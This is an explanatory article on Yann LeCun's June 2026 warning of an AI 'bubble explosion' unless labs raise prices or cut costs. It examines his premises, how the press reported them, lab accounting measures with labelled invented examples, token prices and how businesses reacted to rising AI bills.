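# Yann LeCun's June 2026 warning that AI labs must raise prices, cut costs or face a "big bubble explosion"

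## What LeCun said in June 2026

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, a prize for lasting contributions to computer science, and was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, until late 2025. He then founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. In June 2026 he told the business broadcaster CNBC that AI companies were losing money on their services and that investors were covering the losses. He said the companies would have to raise prices or cut costs, or there would be a "big bubble explosion". In a bubble, prices and investment are based on expected revenue, and they fall sharply when that revenue does not arrive.

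LeCun was talking about frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI that train the most capable AI models. They mainly sell access to large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs run both chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. Private users typically pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, while businesses that build a model into their own products typically pay by the token. A token is a small unit of text or data that the model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one.

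A business's AI bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so it can grow even as the price falls. WinBuzzer's *Yann LeCun Warns AI Labs Face Cost-Driven Bubble Risk* (2026) reports that businesses may pay less per token and still spend more, because coding assistants and other agents call the models far more often.

AI labs pay for two kinds of computation. Training produces a model, and the lab pays for it before the model earns anything. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and the lab pays for it with every request. Both use compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, which a lab owns or rents. At a London panel in November 2025, which The Singju Post transcribed, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, explained that conventional software needs little computation each time someone uses it, while an AI model has to work out each answer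 afresh. A popular AI service is therefore expensive to run, and a lab that charges too little for it loses more money as its audience grows.

### The argument in steps

LeCun gave the interview at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris that drew 180,000 people, and CNBC published it on Thursday, 18 June 2026. The cost of AI was already a subject there. In *Europe's AI wake-up call*, Nolan (2026) reported from the conference that Thibault Sottiaux, who heads OpenAI's core platforms, said customers running many AI agents often asked whether they were getting value for the money. Sottiaux said one of OpenAI's answers was to make its models more efficient.

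TechSpot and eWeek's *Godfather of AI Says Musk's xAI Is a 'Failure'* (2026) both quote LeCun's economic argument at length, in nearly identical words. It has five premises:

1. The prices of AI services are going up.
2. The cost of running those services is going down, but "not nearly fast enough".
3. All of the companies are losing money as a result.
4. Investors, in effect, pay for most people's use.
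5. This cannot go on for very long.

LeCun concluded that the labs would have to raise prices or cut costs, and that otherwise the bubble would burst. He gave no figures or date in the remarks that the press quoted.

Rising prices and falling costs both reduce the labs' loss on each request, so if that were all, the labs could simply wait. The argument therefore also depends on how far prices still are below costs, and on how long investors will cover the difference. TechSpot reports that, according to LeCun, the strongest systems cost far more to operate than users are generally willing to pay. This goes beyond the five premises because it concerns the most that customers would pay, not just what they pay now. If it is right, many customers would leave before prices reached costs, and cheaper inference would have to close most of the gap.

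The labs' losses also do not show by themselves that investors fund most people's use. LeCun spoke of the cost of "running" AI services, which is inference. A lab may earn more from its customers than it spends on answering them and still lose money because training its next model costs much more than that surplus. Investors in such a lab pay for research, not for answering paying users' questions. LeCun's premise about users therefore needs separate evidence that the services sell below cost. Such a lab could also keep its prices and cost per request unchanged and sell more until the surplus covers training, an option LeCun did not list.

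LeCun's claim that the situation cannot last is the hardest to check because it depends on investors. Companies can run at a loss for many years if their investors expect large profits later. In the quoted remarks, LeCun gives no reason to think investors will lose patience before the labs' finances improve.

The reports differ slightly on whom LeCun was warning. TechSpot includes the words "Labs like OpenAI and Anthropic" in the quotation. eWeek's quotation starts with "They're", and The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure* supplies "The labs" in its own words. The difference matters little, because LeCun had just said that "all of those companies" were losing money, which covers both OpenAI and Anthropic. That claim would be false if even one frontier lab made a profit, though the warning could still hold for the rest.

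A larger difference is that much of the press left out one of LeCun's two remedies, cutting costs. The Next Web wrote under its headline that the labs face an explosion "unless they raise prices", although the article quotes LeCun on both remedies. The summary at the top of Stocktwits' *Yann LeCun Calls Elon Musk’s xAI ‘Kind Of A Failure’* also omits cutting costs. Nolan left out raising prices and reported only that companies had to bring costs down fast enough. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* has no remedy in its headline, but its first sentence gives both.

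LeCun's warning allows labs to cut costs instead of raising prices, so the version about prices alone wrongly suggests he predicted that AI must become more expensive. A lab whose running costs fell quickly enough could keep its prices steady, or even lower them, and still avoid the outcome he described. The two remedies also call for different evidence, because whether labs can charge more depends on how much customers value the service and what competitors charge, while how far they can cut costs depends on chips, software and how much computation each answer takes. With both remedies included, the warning is conditional and much weaker than a forecast of a crash. Almost any company that loses money must eventually earn more or spend less, so the substance of LeCun's warning is in its premises, especially the claims that costs are falling too slowly and that time is short.

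In the interview, LeCun also called xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "kind of a failure". He first noted that its founders had "left, or was fired"; *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of them had gone by February 2026. LeCun said Musk had treated that team badly and now found it "very, very difficult" to hire leading researchers. He also saw a bad sign in xAI's renting out capacity at its data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, calling this "the only way he can recoup the cost". When CNBC asked whether xAI could compete at the frontier, he answered, "No, I don't." The two men have feuded in public for years, and Musk has called LeCun "out of touch with AI". LeCun's comments on the departures largely repeated known facts, but the rented data centers are more ambiguous evidence. The tenants include Anthropic and Google, which pays around $920 million a month, according to The Next Web. These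 deals suggest that xAI had more capacity than it needed for its own models, but also that its rivals had too little. The AI division of SpaceX, the Musk company that absorbed xAI in February 2026, nevertheless made an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter.

### What he had said about a bubble before

In January 2025, while still at Meta, LeCun had defended AI spending. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released strong models and said that one of them had cost only $6 million to develop. Investors sold technology shares, fearing that American companies had spent far too much on chips. LeCun called this reaction "woefully unjustified", according to Capacity's *Meta’s AI chief*. He wrote that much of the money was going into inference rather than training, because an assistant with billions of users needs a great deal of compute even if it was cheap to train. He expected inference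 costs to rise as assistants learned to understand video, reason and remember more. He said the "only real question" was whether users would pay enough, "directly or not", to justify what companies spent on building and running the infrastructure.

He returned to that question in June 2026 with a more pessimistic answer. His forecast that inference costs would increase and his later statement that running costs were going down can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The cost per token may fall while a harder task uses many more tokens, so the cost of the whole task can rise or fall. LeCun did not say in the quoted remarks which of these costs he meant, so his claim about falling costs needs to be tested on both.

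LeCun addressed the word "bubble" directly on the London panel with Huang, at a Financial Times summit on 6 November 2025. Huang had just argued that the AI boom was unlike the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, because telecom companies had laid far more optical fiber than anyone used, whereas almost every AI chip was now in use. LeCun partly agreed. He said that many applications could still be built on LLMs and, according to The Singju Post's transcript, that these justified the investment in both software and infrastructure. If people came to carry smart devices that assisted them all day, serving them would take an enormous amount of computation. "In that sense, the investment is not wasted," he said. He saw a bubble in the idea that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence if companies pushed them far enough. "We're missing something big still," he said, in a passage that The Decoder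 also quoted.

Twelve days later LeCun confirmed that he was leaving Meta. The company had cut about 600 jobs in its AI division in October, according to Smith (2025), and was concentrating on more powerful LLMs under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. LeCun wanted to work on world models, which predict how an environment changes, including the effects of actions, and he founded AMI Labs to do so. Fortune (2025) wrote in December that the company's valuation, "spectacular" for a startup without revenue, had added to the worry that AI investment was outpacing the business. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026.

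His language grew sharper after he left. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that a "herd effect" had everyone in Silicon Valley working on the same thing. The newspaper summarized him as warning that the industry would reach a dead end after spending hundreds of billions of dollars (reproduced in New Savanna's blog post *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way*, 2026). In a talk that spring, he said that investors had put hundreds of billions into an industry that was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and called the idea "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026).

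Until then, LeCun's criticism had been scientific. He had argued that money was being spent on a goal that LLMs could not reach. In the June interview he also criticized the labs' finances, and neither criticism depends on the other. LLMs might never match human intelligence but still earn a good profit as tools for programmers and office workers, which is close to what LeCun expected in November 2025. They might also keep improving for years but cost more than anyone is willing to pay. Financial figures can therefore support or weaken his June argument even if the dispute about the limits of LLMs remains unresolved.

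The June warning is harder to reconcile with what he said in London about infrastructure. In November he said the applications of LLMs justified the investment, but seven months later he said the labs were losing money on those same applications and risked a "big bubble explosion". Both views could be right if the demand comes late, because the data centers may prove useful in the long run even if the companies that ordered them run out of money first.

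His change of employer may also have affected his judgment. Meta was spending heavily on AI infrastructure, so he had a reason to defend such spending while he worked there. By June 2026 he was raising money and hiring for a rival approach, and The Next Web called him "the least disinterested person" to give the warning. But in January 2025, ten months before he left Meta, he had already asked whether users would pay enough, so at least that part of his argument predates his company.

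## How an AI lab makes or loses money

Whether users pay enough, the question LeCun raised in 2025, depends on which of a lab's costs their payments have to cover. A simple formula sets the costs out:

Operating result = revenue from paying users − cost of serving them − cost of serving free users − training and research − other expenses

An AI lab makes an operating profit when its revenue exceeds its operating expenses, and an operating loss when its expenses exceed its revenue. Serving costs, which are the costs of inference, grow with use. Training and research costs do not depend on how many people use the current model, because most of that money goes into the next one. Other expenses include sales and administration.

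### An invented lab

Suppose a lab has 90 million free users, who each cost it $1 a month to serve. Another 10 million people pay $20 a month and cost $8 each. Business customers bring in $300 million a month and cost $150 million. Training and research cost $400 million a month. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out all other expenses.

| $ million per month | Revenue | Serving cost | Result |
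|---|---|---|---|
| Free users | 0 | 90 | −90 |
| Subscribers | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Business customers | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| All users | 500 | 320 | 180 |
| Training and research | | | −400 |
| Operating result | | | −220 |

The two paying groups are both profitable and together make $270 million a month. Free users cost $90 million, which leaves $180 million. Training costs $400 million, so the lab loses $220 million a month.

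A second hypothetical lab could have the same revenue and the same loss, but spend $620 million on serving and $100 million on training. It sells its services for less than they cost to provide, so new customers increase its loss. If both labs doubled their sales and serving costs while training costs stayed the same, the first would lose $40 million a month and the second $340 million. LeCun's premise that investors pay for people's use fits the second lab much better, but you can't tell from a real lab's total loss which of the two it resembles.

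Averages can also hide unprofitable customers. On a flat monthly fee of $20, a programmer who runs coding agents all day may cost the lab far more than that, while someone who asks a few questions a week costs almost nothing. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data firm PitchBook, estimated that after the cost of serving customers, Anthropic might keep 15% to 25% of what its heaviest business customers paid and over 60% of what light subscribers paid.

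### Four measures that can disagree

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. For the first invented lab, it is 36%, or $180 million out of $500 million. Companies differ on which costs they count as direct. If the lab counted the cost of serving free users as a marketing expense, its gross margin would be 54%, but it would lose the same amount of money.

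Sales through other companies' cloud platforms cause a similar problem. Patience (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue and lists the platform's share as a sales and marketing cost. OpenAI counts only its own cut of sales through Microsoft, about 20 cents per dollar. Suppose a customer pays $100, the platform keeps $30 and the lab spends $40 on serving. Anthropic's method gives a gross margin of 60% and OpenAI's gives 43%, but the lab has $30 left either way. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) say in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through such platforms, and they criticize the company for not disclosing how much it pays each one.

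When AI labs don't publish a gross margin, analysts have tried to estimate it from spending on compute. Rolfes calculated that Anthropic spent 71 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in early 2026, and inferred a gross margin of about 29%. However, Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, points out that Anthropic's figure for compute and infrastructure covers more than answering customers' requests and "does not establish a gross margin". The error can be large. If the invented lab spent its entire training budget on compute, its total compute spending would be $1.44 per dollar of revenue. Rolfes's method would then give a gross margin of minus 44%, so the lab would seem to be selling below cost when it is not.

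Operating profit is revenue minus all running expenses, including training, research and staff. Many companies also publish an "adjusted" version that leaves out some expenses, most often the shares they give employees as pay. In June 2026, Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter. Rolfes noted that this figure deducted training costs but not pay in shares, which he thought could be between $500 million and $1.5 billion a quarter. Deducting the higher amount would have turned the profit into a loss.

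Net loss also includes tax and financing items, some of which involve no cash. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the company must record the increase as a loss. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) found that such changes made up most of the company's $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put "loss" in quotation marks for this reason and called the company profitable. This kind of loss grows when investors become more optimistic about a company, so it is poor evidence that customers pay too little.

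The measures can differ widely within a single quarter. For July to September 2026, Sacra puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 15%, its operating loss at $567 million and its net loss at $23.3 billion. None of these shows how much cash investors had to supply. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, despite an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Paying staff in shares helps explain such a gap, because it counts as an expense but uses no cash.

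Run-rate revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts a run-rate of $65 billion to about $5.4 billion a month. The invented lab's $500 million a month gives a run-rate of $6 billion. If its monthly revenue had grown by $25 million each month to reach $500 million, its sales over the past 12 months would total only $4.35 billion. Comparing the run-rate with $5.5 billion of costs over the same 12 months would suggest a $500 million profit, when the lab had lost $1.15 billion. Run-rate can show that demand is growing, but it excludes costs, so it cannot show whether LeCun is right.

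LeCun's claim that AI services sell at a loss is about gross margin, which is best measured separately for each group of customers. His claim that all the companies are losing money is about operating profit. How long they can keep losing money depends mainly on cash.

### LeCun's remedies in figures

The table applies LeCun's two remedies, higher prices and lower costs, to the first invented lab, with training fixed at $400 million a month.

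| $ million per month | Revenue | Serving cost | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 500 | 320 | −220 |
| Prices up 20%, no lost custom | 600 | 320 | −120 |
| Prices up 20%, paid use falls by a sixth | 500 | 282 | −182 |
| Prices up 44%, no lost custom | 720 | 320 | 0 |
| Serving cost halved | 500 | 160 | −60 |

To break even through prices alone, the lab would have to charge 44% more, or $28.80 for a $20 subscription, without losing any business. If a 20% increase leads customers to use a sixth less, revenue stays at $500 million and the lab gains only the $38 million it saves on serving them. If paid use falls by more than about 27%, the 20% increase makes the loss bigger.

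Halving the serving cost helps this lab more than a 20% price rise and does not drive customers away. But the lab would still lose $60 million, and it would have to cut its serving cost by 69% to break even without raising prices. If it halved the serving cost and also raised prices by 12%, it would break even, provided no customers left. However, if the cost per token halved but every user consumed twice as many tokens, the lab would still spend $320 million on serving. It would earn more from businesses that pay by the token, unless competition forced it to lower its prices, but nothing extra from subscribers on a flat fee.

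This lab could also break even by gaining 81% more paying customers, at the same prices and costs and with no more free users, or by cutting its spending on training by 55%. LeCun's phrase "cut costs" might cover training, although he had been speaking of the cost of running the services. Whether a lab can cut training that far is part of a wider dispute about how to count its cost.

### Is training an investment or a running cost?

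In mid-2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gave the best-known defense of the labs' losses on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He asked listeners to imagine each model as a separate company. In his simplified example, a lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the lab also spends $1 billion on a successor, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. The lab then spends $10 billion on a third model in 2025.

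| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Training of next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow every year, yet each of the first two models earned twice what it cost to train. In another interview, which The Decoder reported, Amodei said, "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year." If he is right, investors are covering losses caused by expansion, as they would for a retailer that opens ever larger shops before the last ones have paid for themselves.

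Amodei acknowledged that the example leaves out the cost of serving, and asked Collison to assume that the model would still be profitable with that cost included. When revenue is twice the training cost, this is true only if the gross margin is above 50%. At the invented lab's 36% margin, a model with $200 million in revenue would leave $72 million after serving, too little to cover $100 million of training. If the lab excludes the cost of serving free users, its margin is 54% and the model would leave $108 million. So "every model is profitable" can be true or false depending on whether the lab counts free users as a cost of the model.

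The argument also relies on a model that has not earned anything yet. By the end of Amodei's example, the lab has spent $11.1 billion on training and received $2.2 billion. The third model cost about nine times as much as the first two together, so their success is weak evidence that it will pay off too. Even with no serving costs, it would have to earn $8.9 billion for the whole series to break even. Amodei described two ways the cycle might end. Models may become too large to grow further, which would leave a very profitable business, or they may stop improving, in which case the lab would have spent a lot on its last model for nothing. When Collison suggested that models paid back their cost in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to make "any specific claims".

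The main disagreement is over how long a model earns money. Foundamental's *Are AI Companies Airlines In Disguise?*, an investor's blog post, finds some merit in Amodei's reasoning but treats each model as a project that quickly becomes obsolete. If the invented lab's current model cost $2.4 billion to train and earns money for 24 months, spreading the cost over that period results in a charge of $100 million a month and leaves a monthly profit of $80 million. Over 12 months, the monthly charge doubles and the lab loses $20 million a month. If competitors make the model obsolete after six months, the charge is $400 million a month and the monthly loss is $220 million, the same as when the lab counted training as a running cost.

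Models may have short lives. The investor Tunguz writes that the target for efficient models "resets every quarter", and that the AI company Poolside took 52 days from starting work on one of its models to releasing it. He thinks the lasting asset is the ability to keep building better models, which he calls a factory, rather than any single model. That is a good reason to expect some research spending to keep its value, since methods carry over from one model to the next. But a lab that must constantly replace its models has permanent costs, and Tunguz expects labs to keep spending what they earn from inference on training.

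Part of a lab's training budget keeps its existing customers from leaving, and the rest is meant to win new ones. The lab could cut only the second part without losing the business it has. If $150 million of the invented lab's $400 million were enough to keep its customers, its existing business would make a profit of $30 million a month, and the other $250 million would be spending on expansion. If it needed the whole $400 million to keep up with competitors, its customers would be paying less than it costs to keep supplying them, as LeCun says. Outsiders cannot easily tell how a real lab's budget divides between the two, and even the total can be uncertain. *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, an article in the newsletter AI After Hours, puts OpenAI's training costs between $13 billion and $25 billion, "depending on how you count".

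### How LeCun's premises can all be true

Suppose the invented lab raises its prices by 5% without losing sales, cuts its serving cost by 10% and spends 10% more on training. Each month it then takes in $525 million and spends $288 million on serving and $440 million on training, so it still loses $203 million. If its competitors are in the same position, all the companies are losing money. Nine in ten of the lab's users pay nothing, and investors cover the shortfall. With $2.4 billion in the bank and no new funding, the lab would run out of money in just under a year. All five of LeCun's premises fit this lab, even though it makes money on every group of paying users.

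The premise about who pays for most people's use is the weakest of the five here. Paying customers bring in $318 million more than it costs to serve them, almost four times the $81 million it costs to serve free users. Most users pay nothing and the lab does need investors' money, but it needs that money for training. This matters for the warning because, if investors withdrew, the lab could cut back its training and keep answering questions for as long as its customers stayed. A lab that sold below cost would have to raise its prices or shut down part of its service.

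If revenue grows faster than training costs, the premise that the companies are losing money eventually becomes false. Suppose the original lab, which loses $220 million a month, triples its revenue and serving costs each year while its training costs double. Its prices and cost per user stay the same. After one year, it has $540 million a month left after serving costs and spends $800 million a month on training, so its loss grows to $260 million. After two years, it has $1.62 billion left and spends $1.6 billion, for a monthly profit of $20 million. It no longer needs investors to cover a loss, and it has used neither of LeCun's remedies. The loss grew before it disappeared, so a growing loss alone does not show that a lab's business is unsound.

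This requires a positive gross margin, and the revenue has to arrive on time. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, according to Amodei, building and reserving a data center takes one to two years, so a lab has to commit money based on revenue it only expects. If the invented lab planned its training for revenue that triples every year, but revenue and serving costs only doubled, it would lose $880 million a month after two years instead of making a small profit. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, sees the same risk for Anthropic. He writes that the company can easily pay for the compute it has ordered if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation.

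## Whether prices were rising, and how far labs could raise them

LeCun's first premise, that AI services are getting more expensive, was partly right when he spoke. Since December 2025, each new main model from OpenAI had cost more than the one before, and Google had raised its top price, though by less. Anthropic had cut its top price by two thirds and then, a few days before the interview, launched a model at twice the reduced price. Between June and December 2026, most of the labs' price changes were cuts.

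The answer also depends on whether prices are measured per token, per month or per finished task, such as a repaired bug, because one can rise while another falls.

### Prices per token

Labs bill separately for input, the text a model reads, and output, the text it writes. The table gives list prices per million tokens for each company's leading models. Most come from the companies themselves, in OpenAI's *Pricing*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 and Google Cloud's price list. The Gemini 2.5 Pro price comes from *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Puter, and the prices of the two Opus models come from another guide, *AI API Pricing October 2026* (2026).

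| Model | On sale at this price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | from August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | from December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | from early 2026 | $2.50 | $15 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | by June 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | from September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | mid-2025 | $15 | $75 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | by June 2026 | $5 | $25 |
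| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | from June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | from November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | mid-2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | from early 2026 | $2 | $12 |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | until 30 November 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | from 1 December 2026 | $4 | $20 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's input price quadrupled and its output price tripled in about ten months. Google's input price rose by 60% and its output price by 20% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, but a third less than Opus 4 had cost a year earlier. Customers could not buy Fable 5 on the day CNBC published the interview. Constantin (2026), in *The AI bubble, the bills, and the bans*, reports that Anthropic had taken it offline for everyone on 12 June, after the US government ordered the company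 to cut off foreign users.

Prices in mid-2025 were unusually low, so the rise looks smaller over a longer period. OpenAI still lists a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 at $30 for input and $60 for output, and its 2024 reasoning model o1 at $15 and $60. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than either and costs less. The increases affected customers who wanted the newest model. OpenAI left the price of GPT-5 unchanged when it released more expensive models, so customers who kept using it paid the same price in September 2026 as in August 2025.

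It is also debatable which of OpenAI's current models should be compared with GPT-5. If GPT-6 Astra is its successor, the input price rose eightfold and the output price fivefold. But OpenAI sells Astra in ChatGPT as GPT-6 Pro, and the earlier Pro models cost much more. GPT-5 Pro was $15 for input and $120 for output, and GPT-5.5 Pro was $30 and $180. The everyday model is now GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI lists at $2 and $10, 60% more than GPT-5 for input and the same for output. Sol is the fairer comparison, and it shows that prices rose between mid-2025 and June 2026 but that OpenAI had mostly reversed the rise by late September.

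WinBuzzer reports that prices across large providers fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million tokens in one year. An average like this can fall while flagship prices rise, because it also covers small models, which are much cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, a hundredth of Astra's price. The average is therefore a poor guide to what programmers paid if they always used the best model available.

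### The price of a task

Suppose an employee asks a chatbot a question that takes 10,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the answer costs $0.10. A year later, the employee gives an agent a larger job that takes 500,000 tokens. At $2 per million, the job costs $1.00. The price per token is a fifth of what it was, but the bill is ten times as high because the job takes fifty times as many tokens.

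Agents use so many tokens because they work in steps, and at each step the model typically rereads its instructions, the files it is working on and a record of what it has done so far. Many models also reason before they answer, and labs charge for this reasoning as output even when the user never sees it. Puter points out that a short answer to a hard question can include thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI warns in its price list for business customers that asking a model to reason harder can raise the total cost, although the price per token stays the same.

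Labs charge less for cached input, which is text that a model has recently read, and this discount matters a great deal for agents. GPT-6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, have the same list prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, but OpenAI lowered the price of cached input from $0.20 to $0.10 per million. If an agent reads 1 million new tokens and 9 million cached ones, and writes 100,000, the job costs $4.80 with the older model and $3.90 with the newer one, a drop of 19%. Anthropic made a similar choice in September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), it kept Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50 but cut costs for some users in other ways.

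A model with a higher price per token can cost the same per task. GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, the everyday model at the time. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that Astra used about a third as many tokens in coding tests by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. The two models therefore cost about the same per task, and Astra scored slightly higher. OpenAI says it trained Astra to need fewer tokens and fewer retries. MindStudio adds that Astra remained expensive for general questions that take a single answer, where it could save fewer tokens.

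The price of the same piece of work had not clearly risen by the autumn of 2026. Businesses' bills grew mainly because they gave the models more tasks and longer ones. Those larger bills do not confirm LeCun's premise, which is about prices.

### From flat fees to metered billing

Subscription fees did not rise much either. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) reports that OpenAI included Astra at no extra charge in its $100 and $200 monthly ChatGPT plans, with a cap on messages. At Astra's list price, $200 buys 4 million tokens of output, so a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses more than that in a month pays less per token than a business billed by the token. Google's subscriptions ran from $7.99 to $99.99 a month in 2026, according to CloudZero, after Google cut some of the prices in May.

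A lab can raise the effective price of a subscription by allowing less use for the same fee. If it halves the limit on a $20 plan, customers who always reach the limit pay twice as much for each request, while light users notice nothing. OpenAI sets both five-hour and weekly limits on its coding agent, Codex. One faster mode uses up a subscriber's allowance 2.5 times as quickly, and another eight times as quickly. The research firm Forrester wrote in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that Anthropic had recently added limits that "frustrated many of its customers", and described AI use as "still partially subsidized".

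Constantin counted metered billing, in which a lab charges by the amount used, among the changes that reached the AI industry in a single week of June 2026. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, Romão noted in *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* that free access would end on 22 June and that users would then have to buy credits. In April, Google had already removed its Pro models from the free version of its service for developers.

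OpenAI has been moving business customers in the same direction. It used to charge some ChatGPT Enterprise customers by the message, at a rate that depended on the model, but under new agreements it charges them by the token. A 2,000-token question to GPT-6 Sol with a 500-token answer costs just under one cent. A request with 200,000 tokens of attached documents and a 5,000-token report in reply costs 45 cents. Under the per-message rate, both would have cost the same, so light users were helping to pay for heavy ones.

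Metered billing is therefore a price rise for some customers and a price cut for others. It matters for LeCun's argument mainly because it makes heavy users, the customers a lab is most likely to serve at a loss, pay for what they use. Anthropic has partly moved in the other direction. It now includes Fable 5.2 in its Pro, Max and Ultra subscriptions and its business plans, although its service for developers is still metered.

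### How businesses reacted to their bills

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told business customers at an event on 2 June 2026 that the cost of AI had become "a huge issue". Morales (2026) reported the remark in *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*, two weeks before LeCun's interview. According to 赵's fuller account on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *AI成本从"无人在意"到"巨大问题"，Altman公开承认行业烧钱危机*, Altman said that the subject had never come up at the start of the year, when customers were content with their spending. He said some customers now told him they had used up their 2026 budget in the first quarter, and asked whether he could make the models more efficient.

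Altman also said that OpenAI's top user consumed 100 billion tokens a month (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month*). Six and a half years earlier, the top user had consumed about 100,000. Another case in 赵's article allows a rough estimate of the price of such use. Peter Steinberger, the developer of the agent software OpenClaw, used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, which cost about $1.3 million. That is $2.16 per million tokens, well below the list price of a leading model, probably because most of the tokens were cached input. At that rate, 100 billion tokens a month would cost about $216,000.

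Uber's engineers spent the company's entire 2026 AI budget in four months, with individual engineers spending between $150 and $2,000 a month. Its chief operating officer said the spending was getting harder to justify, and the company then set strict caps on tokens (Nolan, 2026, *AI’s free-for-all phase may be coming to an end*). Amazon closed an internal leaderboard that ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Such a ranking rewards use whether or not it produces anything, and Nolan describes employees elsewhere who used AI even to check the weather.

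Nolan also repeats a consultant's story that one client spent half a billion dollars in a single month because it had not capped its employees' use. The story is hard to believe, because at Steinberger's rate the client would have used about 230 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as OpenAI's top user. Even if every token had been a GPT-5.5 output token, at $30 per million, the client would have used over 160 times as many as that user. The better-documented cases involve much smaller sums, at companies that had budgeted badly for a new kind of expense.

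Some customers responded by choosing cheaper models. Philippe Rambach, the chief AI officer of the French industrial company Schneider Electric, told Nolan that the company often used "relatively cheap models" because many tasks did not need the best one. Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at Amazon, said this was a normal phase, because early cloud computing customers had also been surprised by their bills and had to learn how to budget. Amazon sells both cloud computing and access to AI models, so he had a commercial reason to be reassuring. But none of the companies Nolan named had stopped using AI, and all of them could cut waste before giving up anything valuable.

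### How much more customers would pay

Labs could not raise prices, the first of LeCun's remedies, if customers were already paying close to the most they would accept. The best evidence that they were not is how fast their spending grew. Anthropic's reported net revenue retention is about 900%, which means that its customers from a year earlier, including those who have since left, now spend about nine times as much as a group. Few customers would increase their spending that much if they thought the service was barely worth its price.

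The figure is weaker evidence about whether customers would accept higher prices. Anthropic's price per token did not rise close to ninefold, so most of the growth must have come from extra use at prices customers already accepted. A company that spends nine times as much also has more reason to look for savings. It might not notice a 20% increase on a bill of $10,000 a month, but on a $90,000 bill the same increase costs $18,000 a month, which is enough to justify assigning someone to find a cheaper model.

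Some customers pay more for something they particularly value. Anthropic had charged over twice Fable 5's price for Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that about 200 organizations could use, many of them to find weaknesses in software. OpenAI sells a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, at more than three times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers also pay more for speed, and the price of GPT-6 Astra varies twelvefold as a result. It costs half the normal price if a customer can wait for the results, twice the normal price in fast mode and six times the normal price in the fastest mode, which some business customers can use. Labs can increase their revenue this way without raising the basic price and driving other customers away.

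AI researchers are among the heaviest users of AI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, reports that OpenAI's researchers use about $600 worth of tokens a day on average, and some use more than $7,000. Over 20 working days, the average comes to $12,000 a month. OpenAI evidently thinks the work is worth it, but a lab doesn't pay list price for its own model, and few employers gain as much from faster AI research. The figures therefore show how much AI one worker can use, but are only weak evidence of what an ordinary company would pay for it.

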